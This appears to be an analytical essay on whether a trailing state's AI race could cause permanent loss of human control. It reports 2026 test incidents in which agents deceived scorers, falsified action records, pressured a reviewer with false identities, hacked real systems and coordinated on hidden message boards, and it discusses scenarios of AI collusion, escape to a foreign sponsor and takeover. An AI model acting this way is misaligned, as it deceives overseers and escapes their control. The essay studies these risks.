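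The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble in late July with a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its reviewer, who refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also exceeded their limits when they had all the instructions they needed.

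These cases are good evidence that capable agents will sometimes break rules to complete a difficult task. The agents that spent days trying to deceive a scorer were misaligned, but their goal was only to get a pass mark. None of the three reports describes an agent trying to gain lasting power.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents made little effort to be stealthy or to plan for the long term. She still thinks the incident is more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. There is no agreed scale for that distance, so her estimate is mainly evidence of how alarmed a well-informed person was.

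All three incidents happened during tests at leading developers or at a government body evaluating their models, without the safeguards that the companies use for the public. None involved a trailing state. Such a state's agents might be less capable and so find it harder to break into systems, but it might also have fewer people looking for break-ins. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic itself discovered them up to three months after they happened. The lack of similar reports from other countries is therefore weak evidence that nothing similar has happened there.

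### What each choice gives up

The table compares the five choices. Whether a state can undo a choice matters a great deal, because governments normally learn about dangerous technology by making mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophes that allow eventual recovery from those that do not, and points out that nobody can learn from a mistake that allows no recovery.

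| Choice | What the state gains | Human check it gives up | Can the state undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortening or skipping tests | Newer systems in use sooner | The chance to refuse a dangerous release | Usually, if it acts early |
| Unreviewed AI research | Faster progress | Knowledge of how the next system was made | Less easily with each generation |
| Stolen or copied models | Advanced AI at low cost | The maker's monitoring and warnings | Yes, unless the model has spread |
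| AI authority in weapons, cyber operations or government | Speed, and help where it is weak | Approval of individual actions | Only while people can still do the work |
| Open release | A smaller advantage for the leader | The power to withdraw or correct the model | No |

### Shortening or skipping safety tests

A government that tests every system for two months before release is always using systems two months older than its newest ones. The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in capability this delay creates. If capability doubles every four months, the systems in use are about 70 percent as capable as the newest ones. In a takeoff where capability doubles every month, they are only a quarter as capable.

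A trailing state that cuts tests short loses its best chance to find a fault before thousands of copies are in use. Short tests can find common faults but tend to miss rare ones. In AISI's exercise, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers allowed, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. If those were the true rates, 20 test runs would almost certainly expose the behaviour in Mythos 5 but miss it in GPT-5.6 Sol 56 percent of the time.

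Anthropic recorded the behaviour in six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would miss it 96 percent of the time, and a government that then used the system a million times a month could expect about 43 cases a month. The real numbers would depend heavily on the task and the safeguards, but widespread use will expose faults that a short test would miss.

Humans could then lose control of an AI agent during ordinary work. The agent exceeds its authority during a task that nobody is watching and gains access to other systems. Officials don't recognise the pattern because they skipped the tests that would have shown it. By the time they do, the agent may be running on computers they don't control.

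One objection is that tests offer less protection than they seem to. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. A state loses nothing by skipping a test that the system would have passed by behaving well for the test. Testing can also be dangerous in itself, as all three incidents show. But the test records revealed the systems' behaviour, and all three organisations tightened their controls afterwards.

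A state can usually reverse this choice by withdrawing the system and testing it late. Anthropic found all three of its incidents by the day after it began searching. A late search like this requires reliable records and a system that the state can still access.

### Letting AI train its own successor

Handing AI research to AI systems saves the time that people spend reading, checking and approving the work, but the laboratory no longer knows how the next system came to be the way it is. People could then lose control if a misaligned system helps to train its successor. *AI 2027*, a fictional account of a race between the United States and China, describes a well-known version of this scenario.

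Suppose a trailing laboratory uses one AI system, Model A, to do most of the work of building another, Model B, and Model A has a fault that its own training strengthened. Developers train such systems partly by rewarding good results, so a system that cheats undetected is rewarded for cheating. Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. Over a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and test code, and the training reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed to the model's later actions.

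Model A now chooses training examples for Model B, writes its tests and grades its answers. Model A can pass the fault to Model B without planning to. If it counts a faked result as a success, Model B learns to fake results. Model A might also deliberately hide the fault by leaving out tests that would reveal it or by altering records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified part of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but people rely on the same transcripts.

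Model B then helps to build Model C, and fewer people understand each new model. In an invented example, human reviewers have a 50 percent chance of catching the fault in each generation, so the fault survives three generations about 13 percent of the time. If the laboratory cuts its reviews until that chance is 10 percent, the fault survives about 73 percent of the time. Even with full reviews, it survives about 33 percent of the time if the chance of catching it starts at 50 percent and halves with each new model.

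A laboratory may notice a warning sign without understanding it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, after heavy use by the agents caused an outage, the security team closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the affected service. This also wiped the message board, but the leaders handling the response did not know it existed or what it meant. Tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another one. A trailing laboratory could make the same mistake with a fault in Model B by training the model until the warning sign disappears. This could remove the fault or only teach the model not to show it.

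If the problem behind the warning is too serious to patch, officials have to decide whether to stop. Under the rule for the single gamble, if a state with an enmity of 0.6 and a 20 percent chance of winning believes that stopping means certain defeat, it will carry on until it puts the risk of disaster above 30 percent. Evidence that raised its estimate from 5 percent to 25 percent would be alarming but would not make it stop. Officials would also have a strong incentive to argue that the true risk was lower.

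Later still, stopping may no longer be possible. Cotra describes how agents with a hidden presence inside an AI company could recruit newer models and weaken the company's security and monitoring. The unsuspecting company would hand over more and more work to them, until they controlled how it built future systems. If governments and armed forces depended on those systems by then, the agents could seize power by force. Cotra thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to establish such a presence within about six months of her August 2026 essay, but she does not give a date for the later steps.

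The evidence is strongest for the first steps of this chain. OpenAI's account supports the claims that training can reinforce cheating and that people can miss the signs. Nobody has shown that a misaligned system has deliberately shaped its successor's training. Like its makers, a system that tried might lack a way to give a new model the intended goals.

AI systems do not always need shared goals to cooperate, so a misaligned system might get help from other systems, although some might refuse. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated with agents they had no connection to, and some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the group. Other agents found the message board but refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical.

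A company can stop even in a fierce race. After the attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, paused part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it says caused significant cost and delay. However, OpenAI was near the front of the race, the attack had become public, and the pause was temporary. A state that was already behind would find the same delay harder to accept, particularly if it could keep the incident secret.

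To undo the damage, a laboratory would have to work out when the fault began and go back to a model from before then. If the fault is a year old and capability doubles every four months, the older model is only an eighth as capable as the current one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a thorough investigation of such an incident requires researchers to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain models with parts of the data removed. A government that thinks it has weeks to catch up is unlikely to wait for such an investigation.

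### Running stolen or copied models

A state that cannot build the best AI might steal it. Its main target would be the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Barnett and Scher list how to secure weights and research secrets among the open questions in AI governance. A state can also copy a model less directly by training its own model on the other's answers.

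A state that steals only a model's weights does not get the developer's instructions, filters and monitoring, which can matter more for safety than the model's own training. OpenAI reran its hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT, and found that they could cut the model's tendency to break into surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. If the leader's model breaks out of bounds once in 10,000 tasks with those protections, it might do so once in 100 without them.

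A trailing state could lose control of a model it stole. Wanting help with hacking or weapons, the state might remove the model's refusals, connect it to government networks and put it to work. If the original developer then discovered a serious fault and withdrew the model, it would have no way to warn the thief, and might not want to. OpenAI locked away its research model after the July attack, but if a foreign government had stolen a copy in June, it could still have used it.

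A model might even help others steal it. Rendall and colleagues quote researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligent system could send its code, with instructions, to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. This is speculative, since it requires a system with long-term plans of its own. But a desperate trailing government would be an obvious recipient and would have good reason not to examine the offer too closely.

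Stealing a model might sometimes be safer than rushing to train one. Stolen weights retain the maker's safety training, and a careful leader may have done that training better than a hurried rival could. However, the models in the incidents at Anthropic had kept their safety training, and one of them still attacked targets that it recognised as real. The trailing state also doesn't know which tests the model failed or which uses its maker had ruled out. If the state becomes worried, it can delete its own copy, but it cannot recover copies that have spread.

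### Authority in weapons, cyber operations and government

A state that uses AI to make up for weakness elsewhere gets the full benefit only if it lets the AI act without waiting for approval. The state then gives up the chance to stop individual actions before they happen.

The 2026 incidents apply most directly to cyber operations. A military hacking unit would want agents with internet access and no filters against hacking, and those were the conditions in AISI's tests. AISI points out that companies do not release models to the public in this form, but a trailing government might choose these settings for its own agents.

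Suppose such a government lets its agents attack one enemy network. To get around obstacles, the agents break into other systems, including some in neutral countries. The enemy mistakes this for deliberate escalation and strikes back. The government now needs the same agents to defend its own networks, so it cannot switch them off to find out what went wrong. It has lost some control over the agents, even though they have no goal beyond their original task.

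An agent also has to know whose orders to follow. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems without permission, and it paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. An army that gave such agents authority would have to worry that they might obey orders from the enemy, other AI systems or people with no right to give them.

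Nuclear weapons leave the least time to correct an error. The Soviet retaliatory launch system Perimeter kept a few officers in a bunker, and replacing them with AI would remove the last people able to question a false alarm. Rendall and colleagues report that several countries have given assurances about human control over nuclear weapons, but they doubt that every nuclear state would maintain it. They accept that AI might decide more rationally than a frightened person, but it might also overlook something that people grasp intuitively, and an adversary could manipulate it.

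In civil government the danger grows more slowly. A ministry could let AI assess taxes, award contracts or decide whom the police should investigate, and might get better results at first. A government can legally revoke this authority in a day, but it can take the work back only if it still has people who know how to do it. If a ministry has replaced 9,000 officials and can train 500 a year, rebuilding its staff would take 18 years.

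### Releasing models openly

Releasing a model openly means publishing its weights so that anyone can download, change and run them. This can be attractive to a state that is behind, because it gives up little by sharing a model that is not the best in the world. If companies elsewhere adopt the free model, the leader earns less and has less to spend on developing its next model. Outside programmers may also improve the free model at no cost to the state.

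Once a model is openly released, its developer can no longer monitor users, correct faults or withdraw it. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of very capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for instance by helping them to develop biological weapons. For humans to lose control, some users would also have to remove the model's safeguards and give their copies wide access to their computers. One of those copies would then have to start spreading and resisting removal, either through a fault or because someone instructed it to. The developer could publish a warning and a safer version, but nobody could make every user install it.

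Open release is the only one of the five choices that a state can never reverse, because it cannot recall every copy of the model. This matters less if the model is weak, since it may then be irritating rather than dangerous. Open release also lets outside researchers find faults that a secretive government would miss, and it can spread useful defences. But OpenAI warned in August 2026 that many other companies' models, including open ones, would soon match the capabilities that its own agents had used in July. The safe release of a weak model is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when a state releases a later one.

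### Sudden and slow loss of control

Some of these choices could cause a crisis within days, for example if a cyber operation escalates or an agent copies itself to outside machines. Others could lead to a gradual loss of control that can't be traced to a particular day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence because economies, governments and cultures stop needing people, even if AI systems don't plot against people and aren't misaligned in the usual sense.

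The argument begins with why these institutions serve people. They do so partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70 percent of economic output, so businesses have to attract workers and please customers. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a brutal regime tends to collapse if it stops meeting its people's basic needs.

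AI could remove this dependence one decision at a time. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that let AI decide. People have less reason to learn skills that AI will soon have, so employers find fewer people able to take the work back. As companies that rely on AI grow richer, they can influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI. The economy could grow quickly while people have less and less say in what it produces. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

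This risk does not depend on the fourth premise of the argument about trailing states, that some AI systems will use their authority against human wishes. A trailing state could hand over its ministries, factories and research to obedient AI in order to catch up, and its people could still lose control. Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. A trailing state has an extra reason to move quickly, since each decision it leaves to humans may look like a delay that its rival has avoided. But the leading state has much the same incentives, so being behind may increase this danger less than it increases the danger of a reckless release.

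A slow loss of control should also leave more time to notice and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, bases much of his criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* on this point. He argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit feedback that would slow the process. People form movements, parties and trade unions when a technology threatens them, and governments change course. He thinks a society is unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious opposition, and that real history contains more conflict and reversals.

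This criticism is fair to any claim that the slide is inevitable, but less fair to the whole argument, because Kulveit and colleagues do address why people would not notice and coordinate. They argue that each institution people might use to resist comes under the same pressure. A government that wants to protect jobs, for example, may depend on taxes from the companies that are removing them. Neither they nor Jedlička show how strong this pressure would be compared with the resistance.

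Some of the feedback Jedlička has in mind was visible in 2026, when Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found signs of trouble and AISI ended its runs within an hour of the first alert. Both could stop without fearing that a rival would gain power over them. Rendall and colleagues observe that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. A government that believed it was losing a takeoff could use the same argument against strikes, court challenges or a parliament that wanted to slow down.

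Slow and sudden loss of control can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how smaller disruptions can weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A trailing state might spend several years replacing officials and engineers with AI without obvious harm. If the AI then developed a fault, the state would have few people left who could run the country without it.

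Jedlička's own alternative may support the argument about trailing states more than it weakens it. He calls an upheaval a "social singularity" when people cause it because they expect a technological breakthrough, whether or not the breakthrough arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. A government that expects a takeoff to make second place permanent could likewise hand authority to unsafe systems before any takeoff begins.

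## Whether one state's loss of control would become humanity's

The argument's last premise is that one state's loss of control would spread to everyone and that nobody could reverse it. An obvious objection is that a trailing state's AI is by definition weaker than the leader's. If it escaped, the leader's systems could trace its copies, close the security holes it was using and cut it off from the money and computers it needed. The trailing state might suffer terribly, but people elsewhere would still run their own affairs.

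A takeoff should strengthen this objection by widening the capability gap. But the objection assumes that the leader is still ahead, that its lead is big enough to protect everyone, that it can reach the escaped AI, and that its own AI is trustworthy.

### Where containment could fail

The objection no longer applies if the trailing state has cut corners and overtaken its rival. The former leader might have more chips, but it would be defending itself against an AI more capable than its own.

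A leader that is only slightly ahead may also struggle, because attack can be easier than defence. Suppose its systems stop 99 percent of serious attacks, and each attack succeeds or fails independently. The chance that at least one of a hundred attacks gets through is then 63 percent. A state can usually survive one successful attack, since engineers can repair a damaged power station, for example, but weapons that spread by themselves are worse. Barnett and Scher think that some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. A lead in AI may help less against biological weapons than in cyber defence, because a software fix can go out in hours while a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

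However, an AI could do great harm without ending human control. The survivors of an engineered pandemic, for example, could still govern themselves. To disempower humanity, the weaker AI would have to take power and hold it against a stronger one, which is much harder than killing people. An advantage for attackers therefore makes a trailing state's AI more dangerous, but it doesn't mean that the AI could take power and keep it.

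The lagging state's nuclear weapons may deter the leader from destroying a runaway AI, even if the leader knows exactly which data centres the AI is using. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. An AI that still appeared to obey its government would look harmless for a long time. The government would probably also defend the AI, believing that this was self-defence.

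James Fearon doubts whether AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, a trailing state has less to fear from finishing second, which weakens the first premise. But the leader then can't force its way in to shut down a rogue system, which weakens the containment objection. If he is wrong, the leader can intervene, but the trailing state has good reason to gamble before it loses its deterrent. Even a working deterrent protects only computers on the state's own territory, and a frightened government could ask for help.

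The assumption that the leader's own AI is trustworthy may be the weakest. A leader with a close rival may also have cut corners, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. And if one state's AI is misaligned, the other's is more likely to be misaligned too. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to align. If it is hard, the trailing state's system has a 90 percent chance of being misaligned and the leader's has an 80 percent chance. If it is easy, the figures are 30 and 10 percent. The leader's system then has a 45 percent chance of being misaligned overall, but this rises to about 63 percent once the trailing state's system proves to be misaligned. So the leader's AI is less likely to be reliable when the world needs it to contain the trailing state's.

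This reasoning is weaker if the trailing state was so reckless that its system would have failed even if alignment were easy, because its failure then reveals little about how hard alignment is. However, Rendall and colleagues warn that an aligned AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

### A worked scenario with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such a race. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. In February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, but it is still short of chips. In August it has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20 percent, and is two months behind. Its AI speeds up research by a factor of 10, and OpenBrain's by a factor of 25.

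In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. Those in favor argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then splits into a separate version for each decision.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
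| Committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down; OpenBrain later shuts Agent-4 down |
| China's response | Offers large concessions for a pause, which the United States refuses | Suspects that its own AI is misaligned, but settles for a quick fix |
| OpenBrain's later AI | Misaligned | Aligned |
| DeepCent's later AI | Agrees with the American AI to support each other against humans | Secretly offers to betray China to the American AI |
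| Result | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | A small American group controls the AI, and China's government falls around 2030 |

The Chinese AI doesn't defeat the American one in either ending. In the race ending, the trailing state matters mainly because it is only two months behind, which helps persuade the committee to keep a dangerous system running. A month later the gap is three months, and the trailing state's leader wants to stop, fearing both American power and misaligned AI. By then the leading state is the one taking the risk. This ending illustrates how pressure from a close rival can lead to disaster, but it doesn't show a trailing state causing one through its own recklessness.

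The slowdown ending fits the argument about trailing states much better, except for its last step. DeepCent's staff know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own model has the same fault, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government gives in to wishful thinking and picks an alignment method that seems to work. By June 2028 a misaligned successor, DeepCent-2, advises the government and is part of the armed forces. China has lost control of its AI, but humanity as a whole has not lost control, because the American system is stronger and does what its overseers want.

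So the containment objection succeeds in this ending, but several things have to go right. OpenBrain's first safer model speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because the US president has shut down five other American companies' AI projects and sold OpenBrain most of their chips, giving it five times as much computing power as DeepCent. A leader without extra chips to draw on might not regain its lead after slowing down for safety.

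The American AI also has to be aligned, even though nobody can fully check that it is. By April 2028 AI systems have written most of the safety case and the tests for Safer-4, OpenBrain's first superintelligent system. Some researchers ask for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. In the story Safer-4 turns out to be loyal. But Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending to show how humans might stay in control, and they found the race ending the most plausible. The slowdown ending therefore illustrates what successful containment might require, but it is little evidence of how likely containment is to succeed.

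American diplomats correctly warn the Chinese government that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, but they can't help. They offer to prove it if they can examine the weights, and Chinese leaders suspect a trick. The Chinese agree to run American-designed tests on their own computers, and DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it has been in charge of security on those computers. A real government would also struggle to tell a sincere warning from attempted espionage.

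### Bargains between AI systems

Both endings depend on a deal between the two AIs in which the stronger one gives something up. Such a deal can make sense even for an AI that expects to win a fight. Suppose the stronger AI would win 80 percent of the time and the fight would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. By fighting, it can expect 64 percent of the original total, and the weaker AI can expect 16 percent. Any peaceful deal that gives the weaker AI between 16 and 36 percent is better for both. Fearon argued in 1995 that war harms both sides, so rival states usually have some settlement they would both prefer. They may still fight because they can't judge each other's strength or trust each other's promises.

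In *AI 2027*'s scenario, the two AIs get round the problem of trust by jointly designing a successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is to carry out the deal. Both countries gradually move their computers over to it. If one side breaks the deal when 30 percent of its computers have switched, it has to fight those computers as well as everything its rival has. In the race ending, people think they are supervising a peace treaty, but both AIs are misaligned. Consensus-1 inherits distorted goals from each and has no rival left to restrain it.

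This is ingenious but would be hard to carry out. The AIs must be able to build a successor that reliably keeps a treaty, which is much the same alignment problem their developers failed to solve. They must also communicate without their overseers noticing, and the hundreds of thousands of copies of each AI must act as one party. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents cooperated unprompted, but some refused to take part.

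A bargain between AIs is also not necessarily bad for people. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 negotiates over the same kind of treaty and reports the whole discussion to the White House. The Americans get most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 keeps some. DeepCent-2 gives its own government in China a false account, and that government eventually loses power. The outcome for humans depends on whether the stronger AI represents them. A leader that has kept control of its AI therefore has little to fear from such a deal, but if it has lost control, its rival's AI may only make the loss harder to reverse.

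### An AI in search of a sponsor

Lukas Gloor suggested in 2016 that an escaped AI might offer its services to a foreign government, which undermines the containment objection more directly. The AI in the trailing state's data centres would then be the leader's own best system, or a close copy of it. American intelligence agencies in *AI 2027* have the same worry. Officials planning for a rogue AI are mainly concerned that it could escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection.

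The AI would need chips, electricity and protection from its developers, and a nuclear-armed state could provide all three. In return, the state would gain capabilities that it couldn't build in time by itself. This could give a state that had no hope of winning the race a real chance, and it would then accept a much larger risk of disaster.

There are good reasons to doubt that an AI would defect to a state that had fallen behind. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 never tries to leave its data centre, because it gains more by staying where people trust it and let it design its successor. An AI would look for another sponsor mainly if its developers had caught it or were about to replace it. Moving to China would also cut it off from the largest supply of chips, while its former developer kept building better systems.

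The AI may also struggle to find a suitable sponsor. Gloor imagines a government with little to lose, but the AI would also need one with many chips, and few governments are likely to meet both conditions. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies regularly steal American research secrets, but Russia gets little use from them because it has no major AI project. A government might also refuse the offer, or take the AI's code and lock it away for study. No published account of the 2026 incidents describes an agent approaching a foreign state.

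### How the scenario has aged

The forecast in *AI 2027* was too fast. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable predictions for 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, two years of events in the scenario would take a little over three. Kokotajlo and colleagues had called 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for an AI that could replace the best human programmers by a year and a half. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved their forecasts slightly earlier.

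These self-assigned grades are mostly about timing. Nobody can yet grade the steps that decide whether one state's failure spreads, such as secret deals between superintelligent systems. The size of the lead may already need revising. By early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for first place, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong rivals that are only a month behind. If real races are that close, the leader has less margin to contain anyone else's mistakes.

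### Why the loss might be permanent

People have escaped from many bad governments because dictators die, their successors change course, soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers depend on people's work. An AI system that controlled an automated economy would have none of these weaknesses. It could copy itself exactly, so it wouldn't have to age or rely on an heir, and it could replace reluctant soldiers with machines. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to prevent its shutdown.

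In the race ending of *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a realistic chance of controlling their own future. Nothing dramatic happens that month, but officials have come to rely on the AI's advice, the systems that should monitor it are failing, and nobody sees a reason to switch it off. People lose their chance to keep control long before robots can run the economy without them.

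The claim that the loss would be permanent is still a very strong one. If people had even a 1 percent chance each year of regaining control, they would probably do so within about 70 years, so the chance would have to be close to zero for the loss to last. An AI could break down, divide into hostile factions or drift away from its original goals over many generations. But those failures would not automatically return power to people, who might by then have forgotten how to run the systems they depended on.

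A trailing state's AI may also be too weak to hold power for long. An escaped system that needs people to maintain its chips and power stations could do enormous damage, but it would remain vulnerable. Removing it might take years of shutting down networks and rebuilding computers from scratch. The loss of control would be catastrophic but temporary, so it wouldn't satisfy the fifth premise. To make the loss permanent, the AI would have to become self-sufficient before anyone stopped it, or join forces with a system that already was.

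### Whether rule by AI would be so bad

If humanity permanently lost power but everyone lived, whether this was a catastrophe would depend partly on how the AI treated people. It might take land, energy or water they needed, but it could also treat them well. In the race ending, by 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended and people live on generous incomes. If the story stopped there, many readers might prefer that world to their own.

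Adam Bales distinguishes three mechanisms that help to explain what is still wrong with this situation. People are barely incapacitated, because they can get most of what they want. But they are disenfranchised, because the AI plays the key role in deciding the future, and dominated, because it can do as it likes with them. The danger of domination becomes clear in mid-2030, when the AI decides that people are in its way and kills them. Their comfort had always depended on the AI's goals, and they could not protect themselves when their comfort no longer served those goals.

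Some philosophers and AI researchers are less worried. Rendall and colleagues cite Ben Goertzel on the idea that superintelligent AI might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and perfectly rational. They also cite Morgan Luck, who argues that domination by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. People already live under governments that can do them great harm, and many have almost no say in how those governments behave, so a wise and kind AI might well rule better.

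This view depends on the AI being friendly, which intelligence may not guarantee. Rendall and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral truths, and that an AI could recognise those truths without acting on them. A state rushing to catch up is also among the developers least likely to produce a wise and kind ruler. Even someone who would welcome rule by AI has reason to want it tested carefully first, with a way to end it if it went badly. In the trailing-state argument, by contrast, people hand over power by accident and can't take it back.

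Keeping some humans in charge may not be enough. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later work, describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. In the slowdown ending, a small group controls AI that nobody can challenge, and most people have little more influence than they would under a benevolent machine. Because some humans still make the decisions, this ending avoids disempowerment by AI, but it would be a doubtful success for everyone else.

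### What experts estimate

The best-known figures come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. Respondents who were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median answer of 5 percent. Others were asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and they gave a median answer of 10 percent. Loss of control is only one of the ways future AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second median should have been no higher than the first. The answers evidently depended a good deal on how the question was worded or who was asked.

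These estimates are three years old, which is a long time in AI, and they combine extinction with disempowerment. Rendall and colleagues also report that 40 percent of the researchers surveyed saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This isn't an estimate of the chance of a takeover, because an AI that seeks power may not get it.

Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI soon. This is much gloomier than the survey medians, though it applies only if superintelligence arrives. Rose Hadshar, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

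None of these estimates separates out the risk that comes from a trailing state. The survey questions don't cover who would build the AI, whether its developer would be ahead or behind, or whether pressure from a rival would be to blame. Two researchers could both answer 10 percent even if one thought nearly all the danger came from the leader and the other thought it came from the states trying to catch up.

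## How well today's trailing states and companies fit the argument

China is the only state that could plausibly be the trailing actor today, because almost all of the highest-scoring AI models come from American or Chinese companies. To fit the argument, China would have to be close enough to the United States to gain something by gambling. Its leaders would also have to believe that a takeoff is at stake and see an American victory as almost as bad as a disaster. The same conditions apply to trailing companies, whose behaviour is easier to study because they publish safety policies and outsiders can test their models.

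### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the lag are for openly released, or open-weight, models, and Chinese companies make most of the best ones. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the top open-weight models had trailed the top closed models by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points. Chinese companies also keep some models closed, but in the spring these probably weren't much better than the open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, slightly below the 151.6 of Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

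The gap sounds smaller when given as four months than as eight points. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The scores are also imprecise, and Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, about 148 to 159, overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5.

In hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from fewer tests, and warns against applying either figure to other capabilities.

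AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed model did so six or seven times. The two institutes also tested the models on 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

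The measured lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the test questions. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese laboratories tailor their training to the public tests, perhaps unintentionally. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a similar pattern.

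| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | Yes | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7% | 80.1% |

Both models get nearly everything right on the first two tests, so those tests barely distinguish them. Private tests can understate an open model's ability if the tester runs a degraded copy. That is unlikely to explain the PortBench result, since CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with an American model released six months earlier.

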